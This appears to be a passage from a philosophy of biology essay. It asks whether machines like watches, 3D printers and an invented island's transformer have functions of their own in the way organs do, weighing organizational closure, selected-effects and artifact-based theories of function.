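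Organisms don't start from the simplest ingredients either. The human body can't make vitamin C or most other vitamins it needs, so it gets them ready-made from food. Many B vitamins then become working parts of enzymes. Some sea slugs eat algae and digest most of the cell but keep the chloroplasts, which continue to photosynthesize inside the slugs' bodies for weeks or months. Jones and colleagues observe that almost every species depends on others in some way, except for a few microbes that can live on minerals alone.

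So an organism can import ready-made parts, and a strict ban on doing so would deny functions to the parts of most living things. Systems that import parts differ in how much they contribute to what those parts do. Wyder and colleagues liken Truss Links to amino acids, the roughly 20 building blocks from which cells make their proteins. But amino acids can do an enzyme's work of speeding up a reaction only after the cell has joined hundreds of them in a particular order. A Truss Link already has its motors, magnets and battery, and it can crawl before it joins anything. The robot adds an arrangement of seven links, and the laboratory supplies everything else. A B vitamin is an intermediate case, because it arrives finished but does its job only once the cell has fitted it into an enzyme that the cell built.

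If machines and organisms differ only in degree, a self-building machine would acquire functions gradually. Suppose a printer came to make its own bearings, then its wiring, then its motors. On the organizational account, each part would gain a function when it joined the set of parts that renew one another.

### Deciding when to make a part

A machine that made and replaced its own parts might still lack functions of its own. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, revises the theory he and Mossio published ten years earlier. He argues that closure, as they defined it, is too broad, because it leaves open whether flames and ecosystems have purposes. He also argues that it explains too little, because it describes an organism as if its parts simply kept running. But a cell breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, only when ATP is low. It divides only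 at certain moments, and it never makes all its possible proteins at once.

An organism therefore needs what Bich calls regulatory control. A constraint such as a pipe or a simple enzyme always channels a process in the same way. A control constraint acts on other constraints and changes what they do according to conditions inside or outside the system. His example is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other enzymes on or off in response to signal molecules. Control counts as regulatory if it helps maintain the system.

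Bich uses this to distinguish between serving a goal, having one, and pursuing one. He takes the first two from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected in 1953 that a feedback device, such as a thermostat, serves a purpose without having one. A system with closure has a goal, which is its own continuation. Bich adds that such a system pursues that goal if it also adjusts its activities to circumstances. He says that having a goal and pursuing it cannot be separated in organisms.

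In machines, self-monitoring and self-production can be separate. A hard disk monitors its own condition but makes nothing. A RepRap makes parts but does not monitor their condition, so if a bracket cracks, the printer keeps printing until it fails. Whether a new bracket gets made depends on the owner. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), a vanishingly small share of RepRap owners print other printers, and a mass-produced one costs less than a homemade copy. To meet Bich's standard, a machine would need both abilities, connected so that detecting a worn part led it to make and fit a replacement. Wyder and colleagues plan to give Truss Links sensors and let each respond to its neighbors. That would add regulation, but the links would still be made in a laboratory.

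Bich's proposal gives defenders a principled reason to exclude the RepRap, but regulation may not be necessary for a part to have a function. His examples show that real cells could not survive changing conditions without regulation, but not that the membrane would lack a function in a very simple cell that lived in constant conditions and renewed all its parts at a steady rate. Bich says that closure without regulation is teleological "in a minimal sense", and that ecosystems, if they have closure but no regulation, are not teleological, "or at least not in the biological sense". These qualifications suggest that regulation distinguishes pursuing a goal from merely having one, while closure still determines which parts have functions. If so, the cracked bracket remains a problem for the theory, and defenders have to rely on the reply about how often a person must step in.

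### Could closure exist outside biology?

Mossio and Bich accept that a non-living system with closure would have a purpose of its own, but they think such a system is highly unlikely. They count a system as outside biology only if no living thing is one of its constraints, so a printer together with its owner would not qualify.

They give three reasons. Closure requires considerable complexity, because only complex chemical structures could direct a flow of energy and matter well enough to sustain such a network. They also knew of no clear example, apart from theoretical models and computer simulations such as Stuart Kauffman's sets of molecules that speed up one another's production. If somebody found or made a material example, it would have to be so complex that it would stand "at the edge" of biology anyway.

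The lack of examples is evidence about what arises without help, but much weaker evidence about what engineers could build, since printers don't arise spontaneously either. The claim about complex chemistry is plausible for something the size of a cell, but Mossio and Bich do not argue that motors and metal could never do the same work on a larger scale. Paley's watch, with its lathes and files, is conceivable without any special chemistry. Their last reason comes close to settling the matter by definition. If anything that achieves closure counts as nearly biological, then closure outside biology is unlikely because of how we use the word "biology", and we learn nothing about which machines are possible.

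In *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues claim to have found closure in something plainly not alive. Dust grains in an ionized gas can gather into helical strings. They say the strings channel the flow of gas around them, and that this flow produces the attraction that holds the grains together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once. They don't say that the dust is alive, and they point out that in the laboratory someone has to supply the voltage and the gas.

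The outside supply is not a serious objection, since a cell also needs a supply of food. A more serious one is that a string, like a flame, seems to be a single constraint that helps to sustain itself. Hinrichs and colleagues describe no second structure that the string makes and that does a different job in return, so the strings lack closure in Mossio and Bich's sense. Their plasma is better evidence for the simpler kind of self-maintenance, on which Mossio and Bich reached no verdict, than against the claim that only living things have closure.

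## Can a machine have functions as part of the society that maintains it?

Mossio and Bich do not count a printer and its owner as a non-biological system, because the owner is alive. The owner keeps the printer working, and the printer makes things that the owner uses. If the two together maintain their own parts, the printer's motors could still have functions in that larger system, even though the printer cannot make a motor. The same reasoning would apply to a watch together with the people who wear, make and mend watches.

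### Eyeglasses and their wearers

Peter McLaughlin's 2001 theory of function sets three requirements for saying that F is the function of X, which Saborido, Mossio and Moreno quote in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (2011). X must do F or make F possible, F must be good for some system, and F must contribute to producing or reproducing X by being good for that system.

In their 2010 paper, Saborido and colleagues apply these requirements to eyeglasses. Eyeglasses improve their wearers' vision, and because the wearers regard this as good for them, people maintain eyeglasses and make new ones. Better vision therefore helps explain why eyeglasses exist. McLaughlin interprets "reproduction" broadly enough to cover this. A body renews its own heart, and semen leads to a new animal with the same organs, but no pair of eyeglasses makes another pair. Saborido and colleagues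 call the reproduction of artifacts merely "virtual".

Eyeglasses differ from hearts on the second requirement. A heart is good for an animal whatever the animal thinks of it, whereas eyeglasses stay in production because people value them. If everyone came to prefer eye surgery, people would stop making eyeglasses, even though eyeglasses would still correct vision just as well.

Under McLaughlin's requirements, the system that benefits from the function of eyeglasses is the wearer. He holds that only a system that reproduces itself can benefit from anything, and eyeglasses do not reproduce themselves. He does not think such a system has to be alive. Saborido and colleagues report that he allows that "a non-organic self-reproducing system" could have a good of its own.

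Saborido and colleagues (2010) welcome McLaughlin's theory as a promising route to a single account of biological and technological functions, but they find it too permissive because flames and whirlpools could also meet its three requirements. They therefore keep C1 to C3 and suggest a larger system that includes the artifact's users, who produce and maintain the artifact because they use it.

### Noses that hold up eyeglasses

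In 2009, Mossio and colleagues had already included technology in a system of this kind, through the function of a body part. A part's *primary function* is what it contributes in the most basic regime of self-maintenance that produces and maintains it. Secondary functions arise only in more complex regimes, such as the function a heartbeat has when a doctor listens to it. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and they suggest that holding up eyeglasses may be a secondary one.

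Mossio and colleagues treat the nose's support of eyeglasses as a function that ranks below warming air, whereas philosophers commonly want a theory of function to dismiss it as a lucky use. The regime in which the nose supports eyeglasses usually includes the regime in which it warms air, and adds to it. They expect the simpler regime to be older in evolution, so that primary functions will mostly coincide with the effects that natural selection favored.

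A part can stop performing its primary function and still perform a secondary one. For example, after surgery to remove the larynx, a person breathes through an opening in the neck, so the nose no longer warms the air, but it can still hold up eyeglasses.

Mossio and colleagues say that the regime in which the sound of a heartbeat has a function would include "socio-technical interactions".

The doctor's stethoscope and the eyeglasses do not necessarily have functions in these regimes. Lungs have the function of taking in oxygen, although oxygen itself is merely useful on this theory, and the nose might similarly have the function of supporting eyeglasses that are merely useful. Under C2, the eyeglasses have a function only if the regime also helps to produce and maintain them, which a regime that includes opticians seems to do.

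### An island and its transformer

An invented case shows how the conditions apply to a machine. An island has a power station, a waterworks, a clinic and a workshop. A transformer lowers the power station's high voltage to a voltage the other equipment can use. The system here consists of the islanders and all their equipment.

C1 requires the transformer to contribute to the maintenance of this system. It does, because its current drives the water pumps, keeps the clinic's medicines cold and runs the workshop. The transformer is not indispensable, since the islanders could go back to wells and oil lamps if it failed for good, but a part can have a function without being indispensable, as eyes do.

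C2 requires the system to exert some of the constraints under which the transformer is produced and maintained. The islanders test its insulating oil, replace its seals and rewind its coils when they burn out, using workshop tools that run on its current. Its iron core came from a mainland factory, much as a transplanted heart comes from outside the body that maintains it, but C2 does not require the islanders to have made every part.

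C3 requires the system to produce different parts that help maintain it in different ways. The islanders build and repair water pipes, boats and houses as well as the transformer, and they train new electricians.

On these conditions, supplying current is a function of the transformer. Its hum is only a side effect, like the thumping of a heart that no doctor listens to. The result changes, however, with the choice of system:

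| System considered | C1 | C2 | C3 | Status of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The electrical equipment without any people | no | no | no | no function |
| One islander who only uses electricity | yes | no | yes | useful |
| The islanders and their equipment | yes | yes | yes | functional |
| The electrician who maintains it | yes | yes | yes | functional, if it counts as a trait of hers |

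The case in the last row doesn't require a society. The transformer helps keep the electrician alive, and she maintains it. Mossio and colleagues can exclude this case only by pointing out that their conditions apply to *traits*, and that a transformer is not one of a person's traits. The conditions themselves do not specify where a person's traits end.

### Dams, stones and knives

Artifacts made by animals raise the same difficulty. In *Organisms as Agents*, a University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, Nahas (2025) examines artifact function as a problem for theories that base purpose on self-maintenance. Nahas thinks such a theory should handle beavers' dams and the tools of chimpanzees and crows, while granting that it may be unfair to test a biological theory on human inventions.

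A beaver builds and repairs its dam, and the dam protects the beaver. Nahas compares such structures to external organs. Holt, by contrast, counts it against a way of drawing boundaries if it makes the dam part of the beaver. Nahas still classifies the dam's purpose as extrinsic, because the dam maintains itself only indirectly, through the beaver. But Nahas acknowledges that a heart also maintains itself only indirectly, through the animal, so indirectness alone does not distinguish the dam from the heart.

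Found objects are harder for the theory to explain. Someone who picks up a stone to hammer in a stake gives the stone a function, but hammering doesn't help keep the stone in existence and may wear it away. The stone also goes on existing after the person throws it aside and it loses its function.

One could answer that hammering explains why the stone is in the hand and not on the ground. Nahas worries that this stretches the idea of existence too far. Another answer is that the stone exists as part of a self-sustaining cycle of perception and movement. The cycle would then need its own purpose, and Nahas objects that this purpose would be to repeat itself. But someone who waves to a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not another chance to wave.

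A defender of the organizational account can reply more simply that the stone fails C2, so it is useful to the person in the way oxygen is. It also has a derived function, because someone uses it for a purpose. This is consistent, but it means that a thing can have a derived function without belonging to any system that maintains it.

Knives are more promising, because people do make and keep them for cutting. Nahas considers two ways to connect a knife's purpose with its existence. The first is that somebody made the knife because they expected it to cut. This explanation relies on foresight, which the theory has not yet explained, and it leaves out uses that people discover by accident.

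The other explanation concerns knives as a kind. A knife that no longer cuts does not disappear, but a society keeps knives in existence because they cut, and depends on them in turn. This applies the 2010 suggestion by Saborido and colleagues to the kind rather than to each knife.

### Machines that need constant upkeep

The difference between a kind and its members also bears on endnote xi of the 2009 paper, which proposes that artifacts, unlike biological traits, do not depend for their ongoing maintenance on the organization that produced them. This fits a watch, which would still exist after ten years forgotten in a drawer, but not a power grid, whose operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment while crews repair lines and replace equipment. An AI service that a company keeps running because it earns money also needs constant attention. A pacemaker falls in between, since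 it runs for years between replacements but needs regular checks.

If dependence on ongoing maintenance marks a biological trait, the power grid and the island's transformer are both closer to a liver than the watch is. Mossio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the proposal in endnote xi is only tentative, but anyone who adopts that proposal has to accept that some machines are more like organs than others.

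One objection is that people maintain the grid's operation but not its existence. If everyone stopped work, the lights would soon go out but the pylons would stand for decades, whereas a liver cut off from its body soon decays. The pylons do differ from a liver in this way, but the current in the wires does not, since it lasts only while the grid is running.

The difference also shrinks when we compare kinds rather than individual items. If nobody made or kept spoons, the existing ones would last a long time, but eventually there would be none. Spoons as a kind therefore depend on the continuing activity of people, just as livers as a kind depend on the continuing activity of organisms. Mossio and colleagues define functions for types of trait, so their definition calls for this comparison. Endnote xi therefore gives no firm reason to deny that machines have functions in the societies that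 maintain them.

### Whose function is it?

On the wider view, the transformer's function belongs to the organization of the island. The transformer supplies current, which helps maintain the island's way of life, and the islanders maintain the transformer. Supplying current is therefore an intrinsic function relative to the island, but a derived one relative to the transformer as a machine, which has the function because the islanders want electricity.

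A heart's function likewise belongs to the organization of a larger whole, so being part of something larger does not set the transformer apart. A liver cell helps to maintain the body, but its membrane and enzymes also maintain each other, so some functions are for the cell itself. A transformer's coils and core do not renew each other, so although the transformer has a function, nothing in it has a function for the transformer itself. This would remain true if a device were added that detected and corrected changes in voltage, even though the transformer would then behave as if it had a goal.

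The wider view also changes who benefits. For McLaughlin, eyeglasses are good for the person who wears them. Under C1 to C3, an artifact must help to maintain the system, and it can do this without being good for its user, or the reverse. Smokers value cigarettes, so people keep making them, and if we reason as we did about eyeglasses, delivering nicotine looks like a function. But cigarettes damage smokers and do not help to maintain them, so they fail C1 with respect to the smoker. A tobacco company, however, survives by selling the cigarettes it produces. If we treat the company as a self-maintaining system, cigarettes have a function in it.

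### Does the wheel still have only a derived function?

The watch-versus-organism argument assumes that the watch is the only system that matters. On that assumption, step 3, that the wheels have only derived functions, follows from the first two steps. But a wheel also belongs to the larger system of watches, wearers and watchmakers. If that system produces and maintains wheels, step 1 no longer rules out an intrinsic function.

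A defender can restate step 3 as the claim that the wheel has no function intrinsic *to the watch*. This claim holds however widely the boundary is drawn, because including the watchmaker does not enable the watch to cut a wheel. The watch also still differs from the organism, since the heart does have a function intrinsic to the animal.

The restated claim is weaker than the original, which seemed to identify two different kinds of function. If people and watches form a self-maintaining system, the wheel's function is of the same kind as the heart's, and the remaining difference is that the animal as a whole maintains itself while the watch does not.

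Some derived functions, like the transformer's, are also intrinsic functions of a larger system, but others are not, so the two notions remain distinct. The stone has a derived function as a hammer, although nobody maintains it. For the smoker, a cigarette has the derived function of delivering nicotine, although it harms the smoker.

### How far can the boundary move?

If one can always widen a system to include whoever maintains a thing, the distinction between useful and functional depends heavily on where one draws the system's boundary. A dialysis machine, for example, is merely useful to a patient, but it may be functional in a system that contains the patient, the clinic and the manufacturer.

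The conditions still exclude some cases. Nahas mentions a familiar counterexample to theories that explain things by their effects, a leaking gas hose that knocks out anyone who tries to fix it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody thinks that is its function. It fails C1 because it does not help to maintain an organization that produces the hose, even if we include its victims in the system.

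Saborido and colleagues had to decide in 2011 how large a self-maintaining system could be, because reproductive traits such as semen do not help to maintain the animal that produces them. Christensen and Bickhard had proposed that species, lineages and some biological communities are also self-governing systems, so semen would serve the species. The philosopher Craig Delancey objected that species and populations have no clear boundaries or stable form, and that it is hard to see how their internal organization gives them their identity. Saborido and colleagues accept that his objection would also apply to treating such groups as self-maintaining systems, as they define the term.

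They are more hopeful about ecosystems. An ecosystem has no physical boundary either, but its members depend on one another, and the loss of one may cause the whole to collapse. It seems reasonable to them to call pollination or nutrient cycling functions in an ecosystem. They call the idea that ecosystems maintain themselves "attractive" and recommend further study, but do not rely on the idea.

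Their own solution is to treat a parent and its offspring as a single self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either. An organism replaces its matter and changes its form throughout its life, but they count it as the same system because each stage passes its organization to the next through a material connection. Reproduction also passes on organization this way, since part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. They say that whether we consider one organism or a parent with its offspring is only a matter of "zooming" and depends on what we want to explain. On this view, a maize kernel has a function in the succession of maize plants, and the farmer who sows it can be merely useful to the plants.

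The paper does not apply this solution to societies and their machines. It would help explain why the island is the same system from year to year, since most of the people and equipment carry over, but it would not settle whether the mainland factory that made the transformer's core belongs to the system. An actual power grid depends on copper, steel, fuel and spare parts from many countries, and anyone who follows these connections may end up including most of the world economy. Delancey's complaint that species lack clear boundaries applies to societies as well.

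A defender can reply that we choose the scale but not the facts at each scale. Once we choose the island, it is either true or false that the islanders maintain the transformer. That is right, but the argument about the watch also needs a reason to treat the watch, rather than the larger system, as the wheel's own system. Suppose a part's own system is the smallest one that meets the conditions. For a heart, this is the animal. The watch does not meet the conditions, so the wheel's own system would have to include people, and the wheel's function would then count as intrinsic. A defender cannot reply that people could do without watches, since they can also do without eyes.

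Nahas proposes starting with agents, meaning organisms that pursue a way of life. Stating a thing's function then means explaining why it takes part in a goal-directed activity, by showing how it contributes to the agent's goal. The stone, the eyeglasses and the cigarette have functions for the people who use them, whether or not they help a society maintain itself. The watch is not an agent, so its wheels serve the wearer's goals. The proposal makes clear whose goals a function serves, but Nahas concedes that such an approach assumes the goals that theories of self-maintenance try to explain.

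## Is self-maintenance what gives a part its function?

According to step 1 of the watch-versus-organism argument, a part has an intrinsic function only if its own system produces and maintains it, but this condition is not sufficient. Some critics of the organizational account point to things that seem to maintain themselves yet have no functions. Those cases are a problem for the account as a full theory of function, but not for step 1. Functions that arise without self-maintenance are a more serious problem for the argument, as are doubts about whether self-maintenance explains why a part is there.

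### Copied wheels

Ruth Millikan's version of the selected-effects account covers artifacts as well as organs. Roughly, she holds that a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because of something those earlier things did. Genes can do the copying, and so can a craftsman who uses last year's model as a pattern.

Suppose a workshop makes watches with two patterns of wheel. Watches with the first pattern keep good time, and customers buy more of them. Watches with the second run fast, so the workshop drops that pattern. Eventually every wheel the workshop makes is a copy of the first pattern, and it is there because earlier wheels like it moved the hands at the right rate. A biologist who says that hearts exist because ancestral hearts pumped blood is giving the same sort of explanation. This explanation applies to the wheels even though none of these watches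 ever made or repaired a wheel. It also allows for malfunction, since a wheel with a broken tooth is still a copy of wheels that moved the hands.

The first watch was not a copy of anything. On Millikan's account, it gets its function from its maker's intention, and the function of that intention is to bring about what the maker intends.

If Millikan is right, the heart and the copied wheel have functions for the same reason, and only the means of selection differ. A defender of the argument could insist that only natural selection confers real functions, but would then have to explain why. Moosavi complained that Varner never explains this.

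Mossio, Saborido and Moreno reply differently, arguing that a function based on history gives no information about what a part does now. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, criticizes their theory but takes this charge seriously. He notes that both sides accept this consequence and disagree only about whether it is a defect. To find out what lungs are for, we look at what they do in a living body, and how they came to be there seems irrelevant. Artiga thinks this intuition is probably even stronger for artifacts. To learn a carburetor's function, we look at what it contributes to the running of the car.

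The carburetor example shows why this reply does not support step 1. The car neither makes nor maintains its carburetor. If we can still identify the carburetor's function from its present work, then that function depends on its contribution to a larger system, as the causal-role account holds. A watch's wheel makes such a contribution too. To get from "function concerns the present" to step 1, a defender must add that a part's function has to explain why the part is there. A present contribution can do that only if its effects in turn sustain the part.

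### Does the loop explain why the part is there?

Artiga doubts that self-maintenance gives a part its function. Suppose ears help keep a person alive, and the person's body maintains the ears. The lungs and heart also help keep the person alive. If helping the body survive is enough to explain why the ears exist, then breathing explains it as well as hearing does, and pumping blood explains it better, since the heart contributes far more to survival than the ears do. Artiga finds this preposterous. The account would have to say that the body maintains the ears *because* they hear, and he thinks only a history of selection can make that true. A deaf person's body still maintains the ears, although they no longer hear.

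The objection works better for some parts than for others. If a heart stops pumping, the body stops maintaining it within minutes, so pumping helps explain why this heart is still here. But ears that stop hearing may last another fifty years. Hearing makes the ears only slightly more likely to persist, because a person who hears a truck coming is more likely to survive. Parts like the ear are better explained by ancestors whose hearing helped them survive and reproduce. A defender who explains the ear this way has no obvious reason to reject the same kind of explanation for a copied wheel.

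Artiga's second criticism concerns malfunction. Mossio and colleagues define functions for types of trait, so they can count a weak heart as malfunctioning even though it fails C1, the condition that a part help to maintain its system. Artiga asks what makes it true that hearts, as a type, pump. If the answer is that most hearts do, the same reasoning fails for sperm, an example he takes from Millikan, because very few sperm fertilize an egg. It also makes the function of one person's heart depend on what other people's hearts do. If the answer is that past hearts pumped and selection favored them for it, the theory has become a selected-effects account. Either way, a heart's function no longer comes from what that heart does now, which is the fault Mossio and colleagues found in rival theories.

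A defender could look for the standard in the rest of the patient's body. Suppose a resting patient's kidneys, brain and muscles need five liters of blood a minute and the heart delivers three. We can identify that shortfall without comparing this heart with any others, past or present. This seems to me a good answer for the heart, but it fails for the ears of someone who has been deaf since birth and has arranged their life accordingly. Nothing else in that person's body or way of life falls short because they can't hear, so to call their ears defective, we have to compare them with other people's ears or with ancestral ones.

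The third criticism concerns the nose's supposed secondary function of supporting eyeglasses. Mossio and colleagues hold that every function, primary or secondary, helps to explain why the part exists. Artiga points out that noses would then exist partly because they hold up eyeglasses, which he calls absurd. Primary functions belong to the more basic regime of self-maintenance, but nobody has explained how to rank regimes without asking which evolved first, and that reintroduces history. A defender also cannot reject the eyeglasses function just because it does so little to keep the nose in existence. Hearing does little to keep the ears in existence, so a rule strict enough to exclude supporting eyeglasses would probably exclude hearing too.

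Artiga concludes that no single definition of function can satisfy everyone, and that we will probably have to live with two. One would cover what a part does now, and the other why parts of its kind exist. Step 1 combines them, because it requires that what a part does now explain why it is there. That fits hearts, enzymes and membranes, which would soon be gone if they stopped working, but it is a much poorer fit for parts that a body can do without.

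### Parts that do not maintain their bearers

Some parts have functions although they do nothing to keep their own system going, such as semen, which helps to produce a different animal. Other parts destroy the system that made them. Holt discusses apoptosis, or programmed cell death, in which a cell takes itself apart in an orderly way. One of the enzymes responsible, caspase-3, cuts a protein that normally holds back a DNA-destroying enzyme, which then breaks up the cell's DNA. About ten billion cells die this way every day in an adult human. The process clears away the cells between an embryo's fingers, removes damaged cells, and balances the production of new ones. Biologists treat a failure of the process as a defect that can lead to tumors, and they say that caspase-3 does its work *in order to* dismantle the cell, even though it helps to destroy itself along with the cell.

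Holt recommends an either-or account, modeled on one Craig Delancey proposed in 2006. On this account, a part can have a function either by helping to maintain itself, as a heart does, or by helping to produce another part of the same type, in the same system or in another system of the same type. Semen qualifies in the second way because it leads to offspring that produce semen. Caspase-3 does too, because it destroys cells that would have become fatal tumors and so keeps alive an organism that will make more caspase-3. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno reject the either-or account because they think a unified theory is more elegant. They instead treat parent and offspring as one larger system, in which the semen of father and son counts as a single continuing trait. Holt replies that this does not help with caspase-3, because no molecule of it ever benefits from its own work, however large the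 system.

Her reply is strongest if we look at one molecule at a time. But most enzyme molecules wear out and need replacing, and the organizational account can apply to the population of them that a body keeps renewing. The body keeps making caspase-3 partly because caspase-3 keeps it free of dangerous cells. Holt denies that moving to a population restores the loop, since the molecules still perish in the process. I think the population is much like the outer layer of the skin, whose cells die protecting the body that replaces them.

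The either-or account would also create a problem for the watch-versus-organism argument. When a wheel moves the hands of a watch, it helps to satisfy a customer, which leads a factory to cut another wheel of the same type for another watch of the same type. Requiring the whole causal path to stay inside systems of the right type would exclude the wheel, since its path runs through customers and factories. But it would also exclude the reproductive function of maize kernels, because the path from one maize plant to the next runs through a farmer.

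### Too many functions

The philosopher Justin Garson makes the opposite objection, that the organizational account is too liberal and gives functions to things that plainly have none. He takes the account to say, roughly, that a trait has a function if what it does helps it to persist or multiply. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, sets out two of his cases and the possible replies. In one, a gas leak persists because it knocks out anyone who tries to fix it. In the other, each attack leaves a person with a panic disorder more nervous and alters their adrenal system, which makes further attacks more likely. On this reading, the leak and the disorder would both have functions, although a panic disorder looks like a clear example of something going wrong.

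Garson's summary leaves out most of the theory. Panic attacks fail C1, as the leak does, because they do not help maintain the body that produces them. Rider adds Mossio and Moreno's distinction between a mere cycle and closure. The balls on a frictionless billiard table would keep colliding forever, but the collisions would not make or renew any of them. Rider also replies that the organs involved in a panic attack belong to a larger body, which has systems for detecting danger. If those systems signal danger where there is none, they are malfunctioning by the standards of the whole body.

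Artiga offers a case closer to the original theory. A stick and a large leaf lodge in a stream, where the water cycle keeps them in place and they somehow help to keep the cycle going. The system now has distinct parts that contribute in different ways, so the third condition, C3, seems to hold, and every drop of water in the cycle would gain a function. Artiga would repair the definition by requiring that the part with the function be one of the distinct parts. But the problem arises only because he drops a clause from the 2009 paper, which requires a differentiated system to make or maintain its distinct parts, thinking that it repeats the second condition, C2. With the clause restored, the stick and leaf no longer count, since the water cycle holds them in place without making or renewing them.

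García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a harder case against a forerunner of the organizational account. In the 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, meaning that they are networks of processes that continually produce their own components inside a boundary. García-Valdecasas considers a set of three molecules in which A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. Maturana and Varela refused to count such a set as autopoietic because it does not make its own container. García-Valdecasas finds the refusal somewhat arbitrary, since they also held that being a living thing depends on organization and not on particular materials.

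The three molecules also appear to pass the later test for closure. Each directs a reaction without being used up, each helps to make another, and another helps to make it, so a table of what makes what would have a 1 in every row and every column. Each arguably does a different job, since it speeds up a different reaction. If so, three molecules in a test tube would have intrinsic functions. Mossio and Bich could accept this, since they promised to concede the point if somebody found closure outside biology, and they mention such chemical sets among the theoretical models of it. Or they could add a further condition, such as Bich's requirement of regulation. Neither reply would help the wheel qualify, because it fails the test that the molecules pass, and a further condition would only make it harder for a machine to qualify.

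### A definition or a model?

Rider thinks that trading definitions and counterexamples misses the purpose of closure, which is to help build models of living systems. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can combine only two of generality, realism and precision. Closure is deliberately general, so it unsurprisingly fits some odd cases. Rider compares it to the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine that its inventor never meant to build but that shows how work and efficiency are related in real engines.

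The user of such a model has to choose what to treat as a constraint. To someone studying the inside of a red blood cell, the cell is a stable constraint, but to someone studying circulation, it is part of the flow that the arteries direct. Rider's example of the model in use is a study by Maël Montévil, Ana Soto and colleagues, who grew breast cells in a three-dimensional culture and distinguished five interacting layers of constraints, including mechanical forces and the supply of nutrients. Experimenters can add or remove constraints in the culture to find out what each contributes to the shape of the tissue. Rider argues that we should judge closure by whether it is useful in work like this.

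This is a reasonable defense of closure as a part of biology, but the watch-versus-organism argument needs more, because Step 1 is a claim about what a function requires. If closure is a model, its success with breast tissue shows that modeling tissue this way is useful, and its failure to fit a watch shows only that engineers need a different model. Neither result shows that a wheel has no function of its own. Rider's reading moves the theory some way back towards Kant, who also allowed a principle to guide the study of organisms without settling what organisms are. Rider recognizes, however, that Mossio and his co-authors mean to describe the causal structure that living systems really have.

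The modeling approach also makes closure a matter of degree. Montévil and Mossio speak of a "tendency to closure", and ecologists have used the idea to assign functions to the organisms in a small ecosystem on a bromeliad, a tropical plant, even though those organisms may not form a fully closed system. If a tendency is enough for a function, defenders of the argument will find it harder to deny functions to the two plastic parts of a RepRap printer that help to replace each other.

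### Why should persistence count as a goal?

Even if a system clearly maintains itself, why should its continued existence set a standard for its parts? Holt raises this question as an objection to Peter McLaughlin's theory, which requires a function to be good for some system. She reconstructs his reasoning in three steps. The characteristic activity of an organism is to reproduce itself, in the sense of constantly rebuilding its own body. Some things, such as a steady heartbeat, are good for that activity. What is good for that activity is good for the organism, because the activity preserves the organism.

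The third step works only if preservation is good for the organism. Holt says that this premise is so appealing that one scarcely notices it, but no fact about how the organism works establishes it. McLaughlin could say only that the heartbeat is good for preservation and leave open whether preservation is good, but he would then lose the claim that the organism benefits, which was supposed to separate functions from other effects. He also has trouble restricting the premise to organisms, because flames and hurricanes help to preserve themselves too. Since some cells are organized to die, anyone who infers what is good from biological organization also has to explain why survival counts as good and death does not.

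Mossio and his co-authors avoid most of this language. They hold that an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and that this sets a standard for its activities. Holt replies that Moreno and Mossio also ascribe a kind of value to existence when they speak of its "intrinsic relevance" for a living system. A defender could drop that phrase and say only that if the heart stops pumping, the organism will die. That is true, but a river will also dry up if the rain stops, and nobody concludes that the rain has failed to do what it should.

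García-Valdecasas objects for the opposite reason. He thinks that purpose always involves a beneficiary, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar for its own good, and that the organizational account never shows that closure produces one. His three molecules make more molecules of the same types, but there is no individual to benefit, and a "type" or a "set" cannot benefit because it is only an abstraction. He argues that a network of constraints becomes an individual only if some higher constraint unifies it and acts to prevent its breakup. Bich's regulatory control, which acts on other constraints and helps to maintain the whole, seems to partly meet this demand, although Bich introduced it to explain how organisms pursue goals.

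The two criticisms pose a dilemma for the organizational account. If it includes benefit, it needs a premise about value that biology does not supply. If it leaves benefit out, it describes how a system's parts depend on one another without showing that any of them *ought* to do anything. I think Mossio and his co-authors would do better to leave benefit out, because they could still distinguish a cell from a watch. The parts of a cell make one another whether or not it is good that they do. But it would then be harder to defend the claim that this difference explains the standard by which a weak heart is a bad one.

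### Theories made for artifacts

The theories discussed so far were developed for organs, and only some were later extended to artifacts. Other philosophers start from artifacts. On an intention-based theory, a thing's function is what its maker or user intends it to do. The wheel's function is to move the hands because the watchmaker put it there for that purpose. On this theory, parts have functions even in the first watch, which had no predecessors, and in a watch so badly designed that it never ran. The theory works less well when makers and users intend different things. Makers sold pipe cleaners for cleaning pipes, but schools now use many of them as craft materials.

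An intention-based theory supports the contrast between hearts and wheels if it leaves organs to some other theory. Artiga reports that John Searle instead takes all functions to depend on observers, with conscious beings somehow transferring purposes to the rest of the world, including hearts. The contrast with the watch then disappears, because the heart's function is not its own either. Artiga answers that scientists *discover* the functions of organs and argue about them, which would be odd if those functions depended on observers.

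Hurshman (2023), in *Artifacts and intervention*, proposes that an artifact's function consists of the effects that help its kind persist. This persistence theory resembles Millikan's, but it defines function by what keeps a kind of artifact in existence now, not by what led people to copy it in the past. Hurshman's reason is that when we say what a technology is for, we imply something about how people have reason to use it and how to intervene if it has unwanted effects. For example, if a town wants fewer plastic bags and shops hand them out because they are cheap, a charge for each bag will probably do more than a printed request to reuse them.

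Phones tell the time more accurately than any mechanical watch, so the mechanical watch probably survives in large part because people enjoy wearing and owning it. If so, the theory implies that being enjoyed and admired is now one of its functions. A theory based on the watchmaker's intentions, or on the long history of copying, could still treat timekeeping as the watch's main function.

Hurshman's theory also differs from the suggestion that a watch has a function in the society that maintains it. Under that suggestion, the watch must help maintain the society, whereas Hurshman requires only that its effects help keep watches in existence. Delivering nicotine is therefore a function of cigarettes on Hurshman's theory, although cigarettes fail C1 with respect to the smoker.

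| Theory | Why the wheel has a function | How the heart compares |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | people copied earlier wheels that moved the hands | same kind of reason, but natural selection did the choosing |
| Causal role | the wheel contributes to the watch's capacity to tell the time | same kind of reason |
| Organizational | people make and use it for a purpose | the body makes and maintains the heart, so its function is intrinsic |
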